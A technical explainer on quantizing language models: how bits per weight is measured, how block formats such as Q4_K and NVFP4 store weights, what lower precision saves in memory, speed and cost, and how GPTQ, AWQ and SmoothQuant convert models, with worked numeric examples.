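# Choosing a quantization level for a deployed language model: memory saved against quality and safety lost

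## What bits per weight measures

Quantization stores a language model's numbers in fewer bits by rounding each one to a small set of allowed values. Developers usually release a model in a 16-bit format, but the people who run it often use a copy with 8 or about 4.5 bits per number, because it needs less memory and often produces text faster. The rounding also alters the model slightly, so whoever deploys the copy has to weigh the memory saved against any loss of ability or change in safety behaviour, such as declining harmful requests.

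Bits per weight indicates how coarsely a model's weights are rounded. It equals the total bits a file uses to store its weights, divided by the number of weights. Labels such as "4-bit" and "Q4" only approximate this figure, and for some files the approximation is poor.

### Weights, and what 16 bits hold

A language model is a very large calculation with billions of fixed constants, called weights or parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies its input by its weights and adds up the products. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with the smallest possible case, in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give an output of 1.0. The final layer, the output head, gives every token in the vocabulary a score,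 and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next.

Training fixes a model's weights, which make up most of its file. Rose's example, Qwen-3-Coder-Next, has 80 billion weights and takes up 159.4 GB, or about two bytes (16 bits) per weight.

A 16-bit number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size as a power of two, and a fraction that gives its digits. Two common layouts are BF16 and FP16. According to *Tensor Encoding Schemes*, a page on the wiki of llama.cpp (a widely used open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers), BF16 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. FP16 has 1, 5 and 10, so it is more precise but covers a narrower range. Both formats have to round most numbers. BF16, for example, stores 0.310 as about 0.3105. So the released 16-bit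 model, which is the reference for every quantized copy, already contains rounding. Quantization makes the rounding much coarser, since 16 bits allow 65,536 patterns, 8 bits allow 256 and 4 bits allow 16.

### Rounding one block by hand

Quantization software stores each small block of neighbouring weights as small integers plus one multiplier, called the scale. In the simplest version, the scale *s* is the largest magnitude in the block divided by the largest integer available. Each weight *w* becomes the integer *q* = round(*w*/*s*), and *s* × *q* gives back an approximation of *w*.

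In an example group of eight weights, the largest in magnitude is −0.889. At 8 bits, with integers from −127 to 127, the scale is 0.889/127 = 0.007. At 4 bits, with integers from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.889/7 = 0.127.

| Weight | 8-bit integer | Restored | Error | 4-bit integer | Restored | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.310 | 44 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.254 | 0.056 |
| −0.889 | −127 | −0.889 | 0 | −7 | −0.889 | 0 |
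| 0.052 | 7 | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0.052 |
| 0.447 | 64 | 0.448 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.508 | 0.061 |
| −0.198 | −28 | −0.196 | 0.002 | −2 | −0.254 | 0.056 |
| 0.640 | 91 | 0.637 | 0.003 | 5 | 0.635 | 0.005 |
| −0.023 | −3 | −0.021 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.120 | 17 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.007 |

The average error is 0.00175 at 8 bits and 0.0325 at 4 bits, about 19 times larger. Two of the eight weights round to zero at 4 bits.

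A layer adds up many products, though, and the errors partly cancel. If every input to these eight weights were 1, the original sum would be 0.459, the 8-bit sum 0.455 and the 4-bit sum 0.381. The absolute 4-bit errors add up to 0.26, but the sum changes by only 0.078.

Rounding error is at most half a step, where a step is the distance between neighbouring allowed values. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation, in which the error is spread evenly over one step. The error's variance is then the step squared divided by 12, and each extra bit cuts it to about a quarter. The approximation fails for values outside the allowed range, and it doesn't account for errors in some weights doing more harm than errors in others.

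Quantization formats use small blocks because the step depends on the largest weight in the block. If the large weight above had been −10, the 4-bit scale would have been 1.43 and the other seven weights would have rounded to zero. With one scale for a whole layer, a single outlier would do this to millions of weights, but in a block of 32 it can affect only the other 31.

Real formats differ slightly from this scheme. The 4-bit format that llama.cpp labels Q4_0 uses all sixteen integers from −8 to 7. Q4_1 also stores an offset for each block, so its sixteen values can cover a range that isn't centered on zero.

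### Where the extra half bit comes from

The scales take up space too. In Q4_0, thirty-two 4-bit weights take 128 bits and their shared scale takes another 16, for a total of 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. *MXCode* (2026), a paper on low-precision formats, gives the general formula for a format with one scale per block as the bits per element, plus the bits in the scale divided by the block size. Smaller blocks follow the local values more closely but use more bits for scales.

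| Format | Weights per block | Bits for the weights | Bits for scales and offsets | Bits per weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 | 32 | 256 | 16 | 8.5 |
| Q4_0 | 32 | 128 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Q4_K | 256 | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 128 | 8 | 4.25 |

Q4_K quantizes its scales as well as its weights. In the llama.cpp source code, a super-block of 256 weights is divided into eight blocks of 32, each with its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit offset, which take 96 bits in total. (A comment in the code gives 16 blocks of 32, but that would be 512 weights, and the byte counts only fit eight.) Two 16-bit numbers per super-block convert the 6-bit values into usable scales and offsets. Adding those 32 bits and the 1,024 bits for the weights themselves gives 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per weight. Q4_1 stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 32 weights and comes to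 5.0, so quantizing the scales and offsets saves half a bit per weight.

NVFP4, from NVIDIA, and MXFP4, from an industry specification, store weights as 4-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers. *CertiSum* (2026) lists the allowed values in MXFP4 as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, and NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit element. The values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

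The two formats differ in their scales. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 weights, and it must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16 weights, and *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, counts eight available scale values between one power of two and the next. In the block worked above, the ideal scale would be 0.889/6, or 0.148. The nearest MXFP4 scales are 0.125 and 0.25, while the nearest NVFP4 scales are 0.141 and 0.156. NVFP4 also keeps one 32-bit scale for each tensor (a whole array of weights), which adds almost nothing per weight when the tensor has millions of them. In total, NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per weight, a quarter of a bit more than MXFP4. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that NVFP4 takes about 3.5 times less memory than FP16, in line with 16/4.5; the same division for MXFP4 gives about 3.8.

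### Why a file is larger than its format

These figures each describe a format. A deployer downloads a build, which is one file of a model at one precision, and most builds mix formats. Conversion tools give more bits to the tensors they treat as sensitive. The llama.cpp change that introduced Q4_K and related formats, *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, already put the output head in a 5-bit format by convention and added "quantization mixes". The suffix in a name such as Q4_K_M (M for medium) refers to the mix.

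The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists measured averages for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta. The Q8_0 build averages 8.5008 bits per weight, almost exactly the format's own figure. Q4_K_S averages 4.6672 and Q4_K_M 4.8944, although the main format in both uses 4.5. The average also varies by model. An older version of the *quantize* page lists Q4_K_M at 4.84 for Llama 2 7B and 4.83 for the 13B version. Users can turn off the mixing of formats with the "pure" option to get the plain format throughout.

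Published tables sometimes confuse the bits per weight of a format with that of the whole file. Kurt lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits and Q3_K_L, nominally a 3-bit build, at about 3.6. But Kurt's Q3_K_L file is 73.14% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out to 4.30 bits per weight, the same value that llama.cpp reports. *ggml : add NVFP4 quantization type support* (richarddd, 2026), which added NVFP4 to llama.cpp, gives two figures for a Qwen3-4B build, 5.0 bits per weight in the discussion and 4.70 in a commit message, with the same quality score beside both.

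This tends to affect smaller models more, because the tensors left at high precision make up a larger share of their weights. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are an example. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel groups of weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these expert weights are stored in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight. The larger model has 116.83 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, an average of 4.47 bits per weight. The smaller has 20.91 billion in 12.8 GiB, an average of 5.26 bits. Keeping all the other weights at 16 bits would produce almost exactly these averages, since they make up under 2% of the larger model and nearly 9% of the smaller one.

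For *QuantiBias*, a benchmark of stereotypes in quantized models, Ferrara (2026) measured each build's bits per weight directly instead of relying on its label. The method is to read the size and type of every stored tensor, add up the sizes in bits and divide by the number of weights.

| Label | Build | Measured bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B | Measured bits per weight, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
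| 4-bit | UD-Q4_K_XL | 5.235 | 4.901 |
| 2-bit | UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.789 | 2.220 |
| 1-bit | Bonsai Q1_0 | 1.128 | – |

Ferrara finds that the labels overstate the compression by 11 to 40%. In two places Ferrara writes that the labels understate how far a build is quantized, but the paper's table clearly shows the opposite. Ferrara also mentions a factor of 3 to 14, which is how much smaller the builds are than the 16-bit original (16/5.235 to 16/1.128) and is unrelated to errors in the labels.

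The "2-bit" Qwen build mixes nine storage types, so its average bits per weight doesn't show how precision varies across the model. The multilayer-perceptron weights, the plain multiply-and-add part of each layer, use 2.14 bits. The attention tensors, through which the model relates each token to earlier ones, average 3.55 bits, and the output head uses 4.53. The one-bit build uses a single precision for all three parts, and its average of 1.128 bits is close to the 1.125 that the format requires with a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights.

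Even builds with the same format in their names can differ in bits per weight. Builds labeled IQ2_XXS average 2.22 bits on Gemma-4-31B, 2.38 on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.79 on Qwen3.6-27B, so comparing the three as "2-bit models" would mean comparing rather different amounts of rounding. Such differences also matter for memory planning. On 27 billion weights, the difference between 4 and 5.235 bits per weight is about 4.2 GB. The file size in bits divided by the number of weights is a safer guide than the name.

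### Activations and the KV cache

Bits per weight describes only the stored weights. A running model also produces activations, which are intermediate numbers that depend on the text it is processing. Weight-only quantization leaves these in a 16-bit or 32-bit format. llama.cpp makes builds of this kind, and Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation says that the program stores the weights in few bits and restores them for the computation. However, Kurt adds that some of the program's routines also briefly round the activations, for instance to 8 bits, within a single operation.

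Activation quantization rounds the intermediate numbers a model computes, called activations, so that the chip can multiply low-bit numbers together. The software cannot do all of this rounding in advance, because the activations do not exist until the text arrives. Some of the arithmetic still uses more bits. *CertiSum* reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, but that the specification recommends a 32-bit result for the sums.

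A common shorthand gives the bit widths of weights (W) and activations (A). W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. The number after W is again nominal, so a W4A16 build may well average 4.9 bits per weight.

The KV cache stores intermediate results (the "keys" and "values" of the model's attention layers) for the text read so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache is separate from the weights, has its own precision setting, and grows with the length of the text. Some papers include its precision in the shorthand. *ReQAT* (2026), for example, uses W4A4KV4 for a model with 4-bit weights, activations and cache.

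Ferrara points out that two byte-identical files can run in 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, depending on the software that serves them, and therefore recorded which precision the software used for every run.

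## What fewer bits save in memory, time and money

A running model needs memory for three things:

memory in bytes = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + KV cache + working memory

The weights of a 27-billion-weight model take up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, 28.7 GB at 8.5 bits and 15.2 GB at 4.5 bits (1 GB here is a billion bytes). The model also needs working memory for activations and the serving software's buffers.

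Real files are somewhat larger. The uploader bartowski, in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, offers 27 llama.cpp builds of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, including these:

| Build | File size | Bits per weight, from the file size |
|---|---:|---:|
| BF16 | 54.66 GB | 16 |
| Q8_0 | 29.12 GB | 8.52 |
| Q4_K_M | 17.77 GB | 5.20 |
| Q4_0 | 16.35 GB | 4.79 |
| IQ4_XS | 15.57 GB | 4.56 |

Q4_K_M, the default that bartowski suggests, is 2.6 GB larger than the 4.5-bit estimate because it mixes formats. Reported sizes can also differ because of the units used. *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (Fayyaz, 2026) puts the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model at roughly 15 GB, although 8 billion times two bytes is 16 GB. The lower figure fits if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion.

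To leave room for working memory, bartowski advises picking a file 1 to 2 GB smaller than the graphics card's memory. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* page suggests a similar margin, with totals of 17 to 19 GB for a 4-bit build, 31 GB for 8-bit and 56 GB for BF16. These margins leave room for only a short text in the KV cache.

### When the cache outgrows the weights

For each token of text, every attention layer stores keys and values in a few "KV heads", each of which holds a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. The size of the cache is therefore

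cache in bytes = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the tokens add up over all users. Qwen lists 64 layers for Qwen3.8-27B, but only 16 of them use full attention. The other 48 keep a state that doesn't grow with the text. The 16 layers have four KV heads of dimension 256, so at 16 bits each token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

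The cache for a text of 32,768 tokens then takes 2.1 GB. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, reports about 2.3 GB for that length. The formula leaves out the fixed state of the other layers. At the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens, the cache takes 17.2 GB, more than the weights at 4.5 bits. If all 64 layers used full attention, it would take 69 GB.

Many users with shorter texts fill the memory in the same way. Take an accelerator with 80 GB, set aside 4 GB for working memory, and give each user 32,768 tokens:

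| Bits per weight | Weights | Left for the cache | Users |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 54.0 GB | 22.0 GB | 10 |
| 8.5 | 28.7 GB | 47.3 GB | 22 |
| 4.5 | 15.2 GB | 60.8 GB | 28 |

The step from 16 to 8.5 bits makes room for 12 more users, and the step from 8.5 to 4.5 for only six. Halving the precision of the cache does more at this point. With 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, the same accelerator holds about 44 users, against 28 with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. (Rounding the cache has its own effect on quality, so it needs its own test.)

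### The bandwidth limit on speed

To generate one token for one user, the chip must move every weight that the token uses from memory to its arithmetic units. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison, so the number of tokens per second can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. At 1,000 GB/s, the 27-billion-weight model can reach at most 18.5 tokens per second at 16 bits, 34.9 at 8.5 bits and 65.8 at 4.5 bits.

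The chip also has to read the KV cache for every token. With a full 262,144-token context, the limits fall to 14.0 tokens per second at 16 bits and 30.9 at 4.5 bits, and the smaller build's speed advantage drops from 3.6 times to 2.2 times.

Actual speeds are well below these limits. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected published timings for models of 9 to 20 billion weights. One set of timings is for Qwen2.5-14B on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU with a memory bandwidth of about 2,000 GB/s. The 16-bit original took up 28 GB and produced 46 tokens per second, against a limit of 71. A 4-bit build took up 10 GB and produced 98 tokens per second, against a limit of 201. Memory fell by a factor of 2.8, while speed rose by a factor of 2.12. Kadvani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to converting the weights back to 16 bits, computing attention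 and reading the cache, none of which shrinks with the weights.

Some models can get past the limit with extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model then checks those predictions in a single pass over its weights. The builds from bartowski include these layers.

### Many users and long prompts

A busy server handles many requests as a batch. It reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with the number of users. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. The time for one step is roughly the larger of

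reading time = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 ÷ bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × weights × users ÷ operations per second

and the two are equal when the number of users is (bits per weight ÷ 16) × (operations per second ÷ bandwidth). For the A100, Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, give 312 trillion 16-bit operations and 2 trillion bytes per second. On those figures the 16-bit original reaches the arithmetic limit at 156 users and a 4.5-bit build at 44. A weight-only build converts its weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so it has just as much arithmetic to do as the original. Its advantage starts to shrink at 44 users and is gone by 156, at least in this simple model, which ignores the cache.

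Measured speedups also shrink as the number of requests grows. Kadvani and colleagues found that a 4-bit build of Google's Gemma 3 12B on an H100, the A100's successor, was 1.37 times as fast as the original with one request and 1.02 times as fast with 256. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) reports a similar decline on A5000 workstation cards, from about 2.5 times as fast to a little over 1.

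Long prompts have this effect even with a single user, because the model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. On the A100, the 4-bit gain for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 2.12 to 1.64 times with a prompt of 30,720 tokens.

When arithmetic is the bottleneck, quantizing the activations as well as the weights can help. NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, run 8-bit floating-point (FP8) arithmetic at twice their 16-bit rate. On the H20, another Hopper chip, an FP8 build of Qwen3-14B and a 4-bit weight-only build both roughly doubled the original's speed on a one-token prompt. On a 30,720-token prompt, the FP8 build ran at 1.68 times the original's speed and the 4-bit build at 1.42 times.

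### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights but uses only some of them for each token. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active per token. At 16 bits per weight, it needs about 1,003 GB of memory but reads only 47 GB per token, less than the 27-billion-weight model above does. At 4.5 bits throughout, it would need 282 GB and read 13 GB per token.

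Batching helps these models less, because different tokens go to different experts. As the batch grows, the chip soon reads nearly all the weights, while each expert does arithmetic for only a fraction of the users. By the calculation above, Beam would reach the arithmetic limit at a batch about 21 times larger than a conventional model would (501.3 ÷ 23.4), so quantization should keep speeding it up at larger batch sizes. In practice, the tensors left at 16 bits reduce the gain. In gpt-oss-20b, these include the non-expert weights, which every token passes through, so the bytes read per token shrink less than the file does. Even so, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports 488 tokens per second for that model on a single 16 GB consumer card, with short texts.

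### Measured speed and cost

The broadest comparison, *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), is almost two years old. Using vLLM, a widely used serving program, they timed three sizes of Llama 3.1 on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU. They tested seven tasks, from code completion to summarization, and priced them at October 2024 rental rates. W8A8 means 8-bit integers on the A6000 and A100, and FP8 on the H100. All figures are relative to the 16-bit original.

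| Model and GPU | Single requests, cost reduction: W8A8 | W4A16 | Batches, throughput gain: W8A8 | W4A16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, A6000 | 1.54× | 2.39× | 1.38× | 1.08× |
| 70B, A6000 | 1.94× | 2.96× | 1.91× | 1.92× |
| 70B, A100 | 1.81× | 2.67× | 1.87× | 1.64× |
| 70B, H100 | 1.84× | 2.11× | 1.77× | 1.55× |
| 405B, A100 | 3.27× | 6.38× | 2.53× | 2.21× |
| 405B, H100 | 3.17× | 5.15× | 3.04× | 3.09× |

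W4A16 was the cheapest format for single requests in every row. In continuous batches, where the server keeps adding new requests to those in progress, W8A8 was cheapest in four rows and marginally behind in two. On the A6000, 4-bit weights helped the 8B model mainly in code completion and code fixing, the two tasks with the longest outputs. In four of the other five tasks, including summarization, the model handled 3 to 7% fewer queries per dollar at W4A16 than at 16 bits. The batch tests used a fixed number of GPUs in an arrangement tuned for the unquantized model, so they may understate how well a quantized model would perform in an arrangement tuned for it.

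None of those GPUs could use 4-bit floating-point formats in their arithmetic, but NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B on one B200. In large batches, a variant of MXFP4 with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) produced around 15,000 tokens per second, 2.2 times the 16-bit rate and 1.3 times the FP8 rate. In small batches it gained little or nothing, partly because nobody had optimized its routines for them. A weight-only 4-bit build did better there, with about 20% lower latency than FP8. The division Kurtić and colleagues found between small and large batches therefore seems to hold on newer hardware, except that W4A4 can now replace W8A8.

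*ReQAT* reports larger gains for NVFP4, with up to 3.13 times the 16-bit throughput on a B200 and up to 3.93 times on the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. The test used 1,000 requests with 512-token prompts, in batches of up to 256. Part of the gain comes from faster arithmetic and the rest from larger batches, which fit because the weights and the cache take less memory. At 16,000 output tokens, the cache filled the memory again and the speedup leveled off.

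Consumer cards gain less. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* reports that NVFP4 has about 1.6 times the throughput of 16-bit while using 41% less energy, and 31% higher throughput than W4A16. Unsloth advertises its NVFP4 build of Qwen3.8-27B as "about 2.5x faster" but doesn't name the build it compares with, so the number is of little use for planning.

Timings for mid-size models are still incomplete. Kadvani and colleagues searched up to October 5, 2026 for timings from vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, and found none for FP8 with more than one request at a time. The case for using FP8 on a busy server with a 14-billion-weight model therefore depends on the arithmetic above and on tests of other models.

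Their Gemma timings also allow a rough estimate of cost. The test used 256 input and 256 output tokens per request. At the 2024 price of $3.29 per hour for an H100, a million output tokens cost:

| Requests at once | 16-bit original | 4-bit weights |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $13.32 | $9.75 |
| 256 | $0.196 | $0.193 |

Filling the batch cut the cost by a factor of nearly 70, while 4-bit weights cut it by at most 27%. Rental prices have surely changed since, but these ratios don't depend on them. With enough traffic, the main financial reason to quantize is to fit a larger batch or rent fewer GPUs.

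### Savings that come in steps

Most providers rent only whole GPUs, so a smaller model often saves no money until it fits on fewer of them. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 GB at 16 bits, which takes two 80 GB A100s. At 8 bits it fits on one. In a chat task tested by Kurtić and colleagues, the 8-bit model took 13.8 seconds per query, slightly longer than the 16-bit model's 12.9, but it handled 146 queries per dollar instead of 78. The saving came entirely from using one GPU instead of two. The 4-bit model also needed one GPU, but it took only 9.2 seconds per query and so handled 220 queries per dollar.

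The steps are larger for the 405B model. Its 16-bit weights take up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight A100s, and the tests used 16 GPUs. The 8-bit version ran on eight GPUs and the 4-bit version on four. Both answered in under 13 seconds, compared with 20.9 seconds for the 16-bit version, partly because fewer GPUs had to exchange data.

The benefit of quantizing Qwen3.8-27B depends largely on the card's memory. The 29 GB Q8_0 file doesn't fit on a 24 GB consumer card, but Migdał finds that a 17 GB Q4_K_M build does, with room for about 64,000 tokens of context. An 80 GB accelerator can hold the 16-bit original, so quantizing it doesn't reduce the number of devices needed and only frees memory for the cache. If a build is slightly too large for the card, the software can keep part of it in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

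### When the chip or the software lacks the format

A format speeds up arithmetic only if the chip can multiply numbers in it. Otherwise, as Singh and colleagues explain, the software converts the numbers back to 16 or 32 bits, and the only gain comes from using less memory. That still helps when serving a single user, because reading the weights is the bottleneck, but it mostly doesn't help with a large batch.

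The A100 is an Ampere GPU, and Ampere GPUs have no FP8 arithmetic. According to Kadvani and colleagues, vLLM still accepts FP8 builds on Ampere but treats them as weight-only. They expect a speedup of about 1.5 times for a single request, in line with an 8-bit integer build, whose weights take the same space.

Even a Blackwell chip may not run an NVFP4 build entirely in 4-bit arithmetic. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) recorded which routines vLLM chose at start-up. An NVFP4 build of Llama-3.1-8B used 4-bit arithmetic, but the NVFP4 build of Qwen3.6-27B mixed formats, and vLLM ran some of its layers through a weight-only routine. The start-up log lists these choices, so it is worth checking before paying for a faster chip.

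Fewer bits can slow a model down. *HoliBench* (2026) tested 4-bit weights with bitsandbytes, a popular quantization library. On an RTX 3070 gaming card, models with 4 billion weights responded 54 to 60% faster. Models under 1 billion weights took 43 to 131% longer, because converting their weights back to 16 bits took more time than reading less data saved. On an A5000, every model tested slowed down. One that had sped up by 54% on the RTX 3070 slowed down by 48%.

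The A5000 itself doesn't cause the slowdown, since *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* measured its two-and-a-half-fold gain on the same type of card with different software. *HoliBench* attributes the slowdown to bitsandbytes routines that lack optimized code for professional cards. Better serving software can also speed up a model without quantization. In the *Decomposing* tests, switching to a faster program while keeping the weights at 16 bits accounted for about two thirds of the total speedup at the largest batch.

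## How a model is converted to fewer bits

Two builds with the same bits per weight can perform quite differently if different methods produced them. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, compared three 4-bit builds of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a coding model from Meta, on a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. All three had one scale for every 128 weights. The 16-bit original solved 38.5% of the problems at the first attempt. A build made by simple rounding solved 37.5%, one made with a method called GPTQ solved 32.0%, and one made with their own method, AWQ, solved 40.6%. (AWQ's lead over the original could easily be noise.)

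All three methods are forms of post-training quantization, which converts a finished model without retraining it. GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data, sample text that the software runs through the model to find which weights need the most precision.

### Rounding to nearest

The simplest method is the one worked through above with eight weights. It needs no input except the weights themselves.

Rounding alone is usually enough at 8 bits. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on 22 tasks. With 8-bit rounding, the average score was within 0.001 of the original's on a scale from 0 to 1. GPTQ and AWQ made practically no difference at that precision.

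Rounding ignores the inputs each weight will be multiplied by, and this matters more at lower precision. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, measured the effect on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For Meta's OPT-175B, 4-bit rounding raised perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, which is worse than the unquantized 13-billion-weight model of the same family. At 3 bits it reached about 7,300, so the model was useless. These results come from a harsh version of rounding, though, with one scale for a whole row of weights. Current formats use one scale for each block of 16 or 32 weights.

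### GPTQ

GPTQ tries to preserve what a layer computes, even if individual weights end up further from their original values. If *W* holds a layer's weights and *X* the inputs that the layer receives from the calibration text, the software looks for quantized weights *Ŵ* that make

‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

as small as possible. This is the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization, added up over the sample. The procedure has four steps:

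1. Run the calibration text through the model and compute *H* = 2*XX*ᵀ for the layer, which records how large the inputs are and how they vary together.
2. Round the weights that multiply the first input.
3. Adjust all the weights not yet rounded to offset the error. If weight *w* at position *q* was rounded to *ŵ*, the others change by −(*w* − *ŵ*) ÷ [*H*⁻¹]*qq* times column *q* of *H*⁻¹.
4. Repeat for the next input until every weight is rounded, then move on through the model, feeding each new group of layers the outputs of those already quantized.

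Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.34 and 0.24, the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, and the two inputs are nearly equal throughout the calibration text. Rounding to nearest gives 0.3 and 0.2. With both inputs at 1, the output falls from 0.58 to 0.50. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.3, but it adds the missing 0.04 to the second, raising it to 0.28, which rounds to 0.3. The output is then 0.60, much closer to the original.

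GPTQ can be less accurate than plain rounding on text that differs from the calibration text, because its adjustment relies on a relationship between the inputs that may not hold there. In the example, if a later text activates only the second input, GPTQ's output is off by 0.06 and plain rounding's by 0.04.

Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from randomly crawled web pages. Converting OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on one A100. The converted model's perplexity was 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits, compared with 10.54 and 7,300 for rounding on the same grid of allowed values. At 4 bits, the gain over rounding was smaller on BLOOM-176B, where rounding raised perplexity from 8.11 to 8.37 and GPTQ raised it to 8.21.

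GPTQ doesn't always give lower perplexity than rounding. For the 7-billion-weight version of the first LLaMA, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.96 with 4-bit rounding, 6.22 with GPTQ, and 5.83 with a GPTQ variant that processes the weights in a different order. A model labeled "GPTQ" may have been made with either version of the method.

### AWQ

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) grew out of an experiment on which weights matter. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but kept 1% of its channels at 16 bits. A channel is all the weights in a layer that multiply one input. The model's perplexity was 10.86 before rounding and 23.54 when everything was rounded. Keeping the channels with the largest weights at 16 bits hardly helped (22.37), and keeping random ones didn't help at all (24.23). Keeping the channels with the largest inputs lowered perplexity to 11.39.

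Storing scattered channels at a different precision slows the chip down, so AWQ instead protects them by multiplying their weights by a factor *s* before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by *s*. Without rounding, the two changes would cancel exactly.

In the block of eight weights above, the largest weight is −0.889, the 4-bit scale is 0.127, and the weight 0.052 rounds to zero. Multiplying that weight by *s* = 2 gives 0.104, which rounds to 0.127. Dividing by 2 then gives 0.0635, so the error shrinks from 0.052 to about 0.012. With an input of 20, the output error falls from 1.04 to 0.23. The other weights are unaffected because the largest one still sets the scale.

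If the scaling factor *s* is too large, a protected weight becomes the largest in its block, which widens the rounding step for the block's other weights. On OPT-6.7B, raising *s* from 2 to 4 increased perplexity from 11.92 to 12.36. The software therefore computes *s* for each channel by taking the average size of the channel's inputs and raising that average to a power between 0 and 1. It tries a range of powers and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

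AWQ tools usually also clip the largest weights to narrow the range, and how they clip can determine whether the quantized model works at all. Gong, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMC* that the default AWQ code clipped weights to a range centered on zero even when the 2-bit format allowed an off-center range. This gave Llama-2-70B a perplexity of about 68,000. Matching the clipping to the format lowered it to 6.49 without changing the method or the number of bits.

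### Activation outliers and SmoothQuant

Formats such as W8A8 also round the activations, which are harder to round than weights. In large models, a few channels carry activations about 100 times larger than the rest. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that these channels are the same for every token.

If two channels have largest activations of 0.6 and 60 and share one 8-bit scale, the scale must be 60/127, or about 0.47, to cover the outlier. The first channel can then use only three of the format's 255 values (−0.47, 0 and 0.47), and an activation of 0.2 rounds to zero.

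Using a separate scale for each channel preserves accuracy, while a separate scale for each token doesn't help, since every token contains the outliers. On OPT-66B, Xiao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 69.5% on four tasks at 16 bits. At 8 bits, accuracy was 33.1% with one scale for all activations, 32.9% with one per token and 69.4% with one per channel. But the chip's fast 8-bit routines add up products across channels without rescaling them along the way, so the per-channel version worked only in simulation.

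SmoothQuant shrinks the outliers before any rounding takes place. It divides the activations in channel *j* by a factor *s* and multiplies the channel's weights by the same factor, with

*s* = (largest activation in channel *j*)^α ÷ (largest weight in channel *j*)^(1−α)

Suppose the largest weight in both channels is 0.6 and α is 0.5. Then *s* is 1 for the first channel and 10 for the second. The second channel's largest activation falls from 60 to 6, its largest weight rises from 0.6 to 6, and their product stays at 36. The activation scale becomes 6/127, or 0.047, so an activation of 0.2 in the first channel rounds to 0.19 instead of zero.

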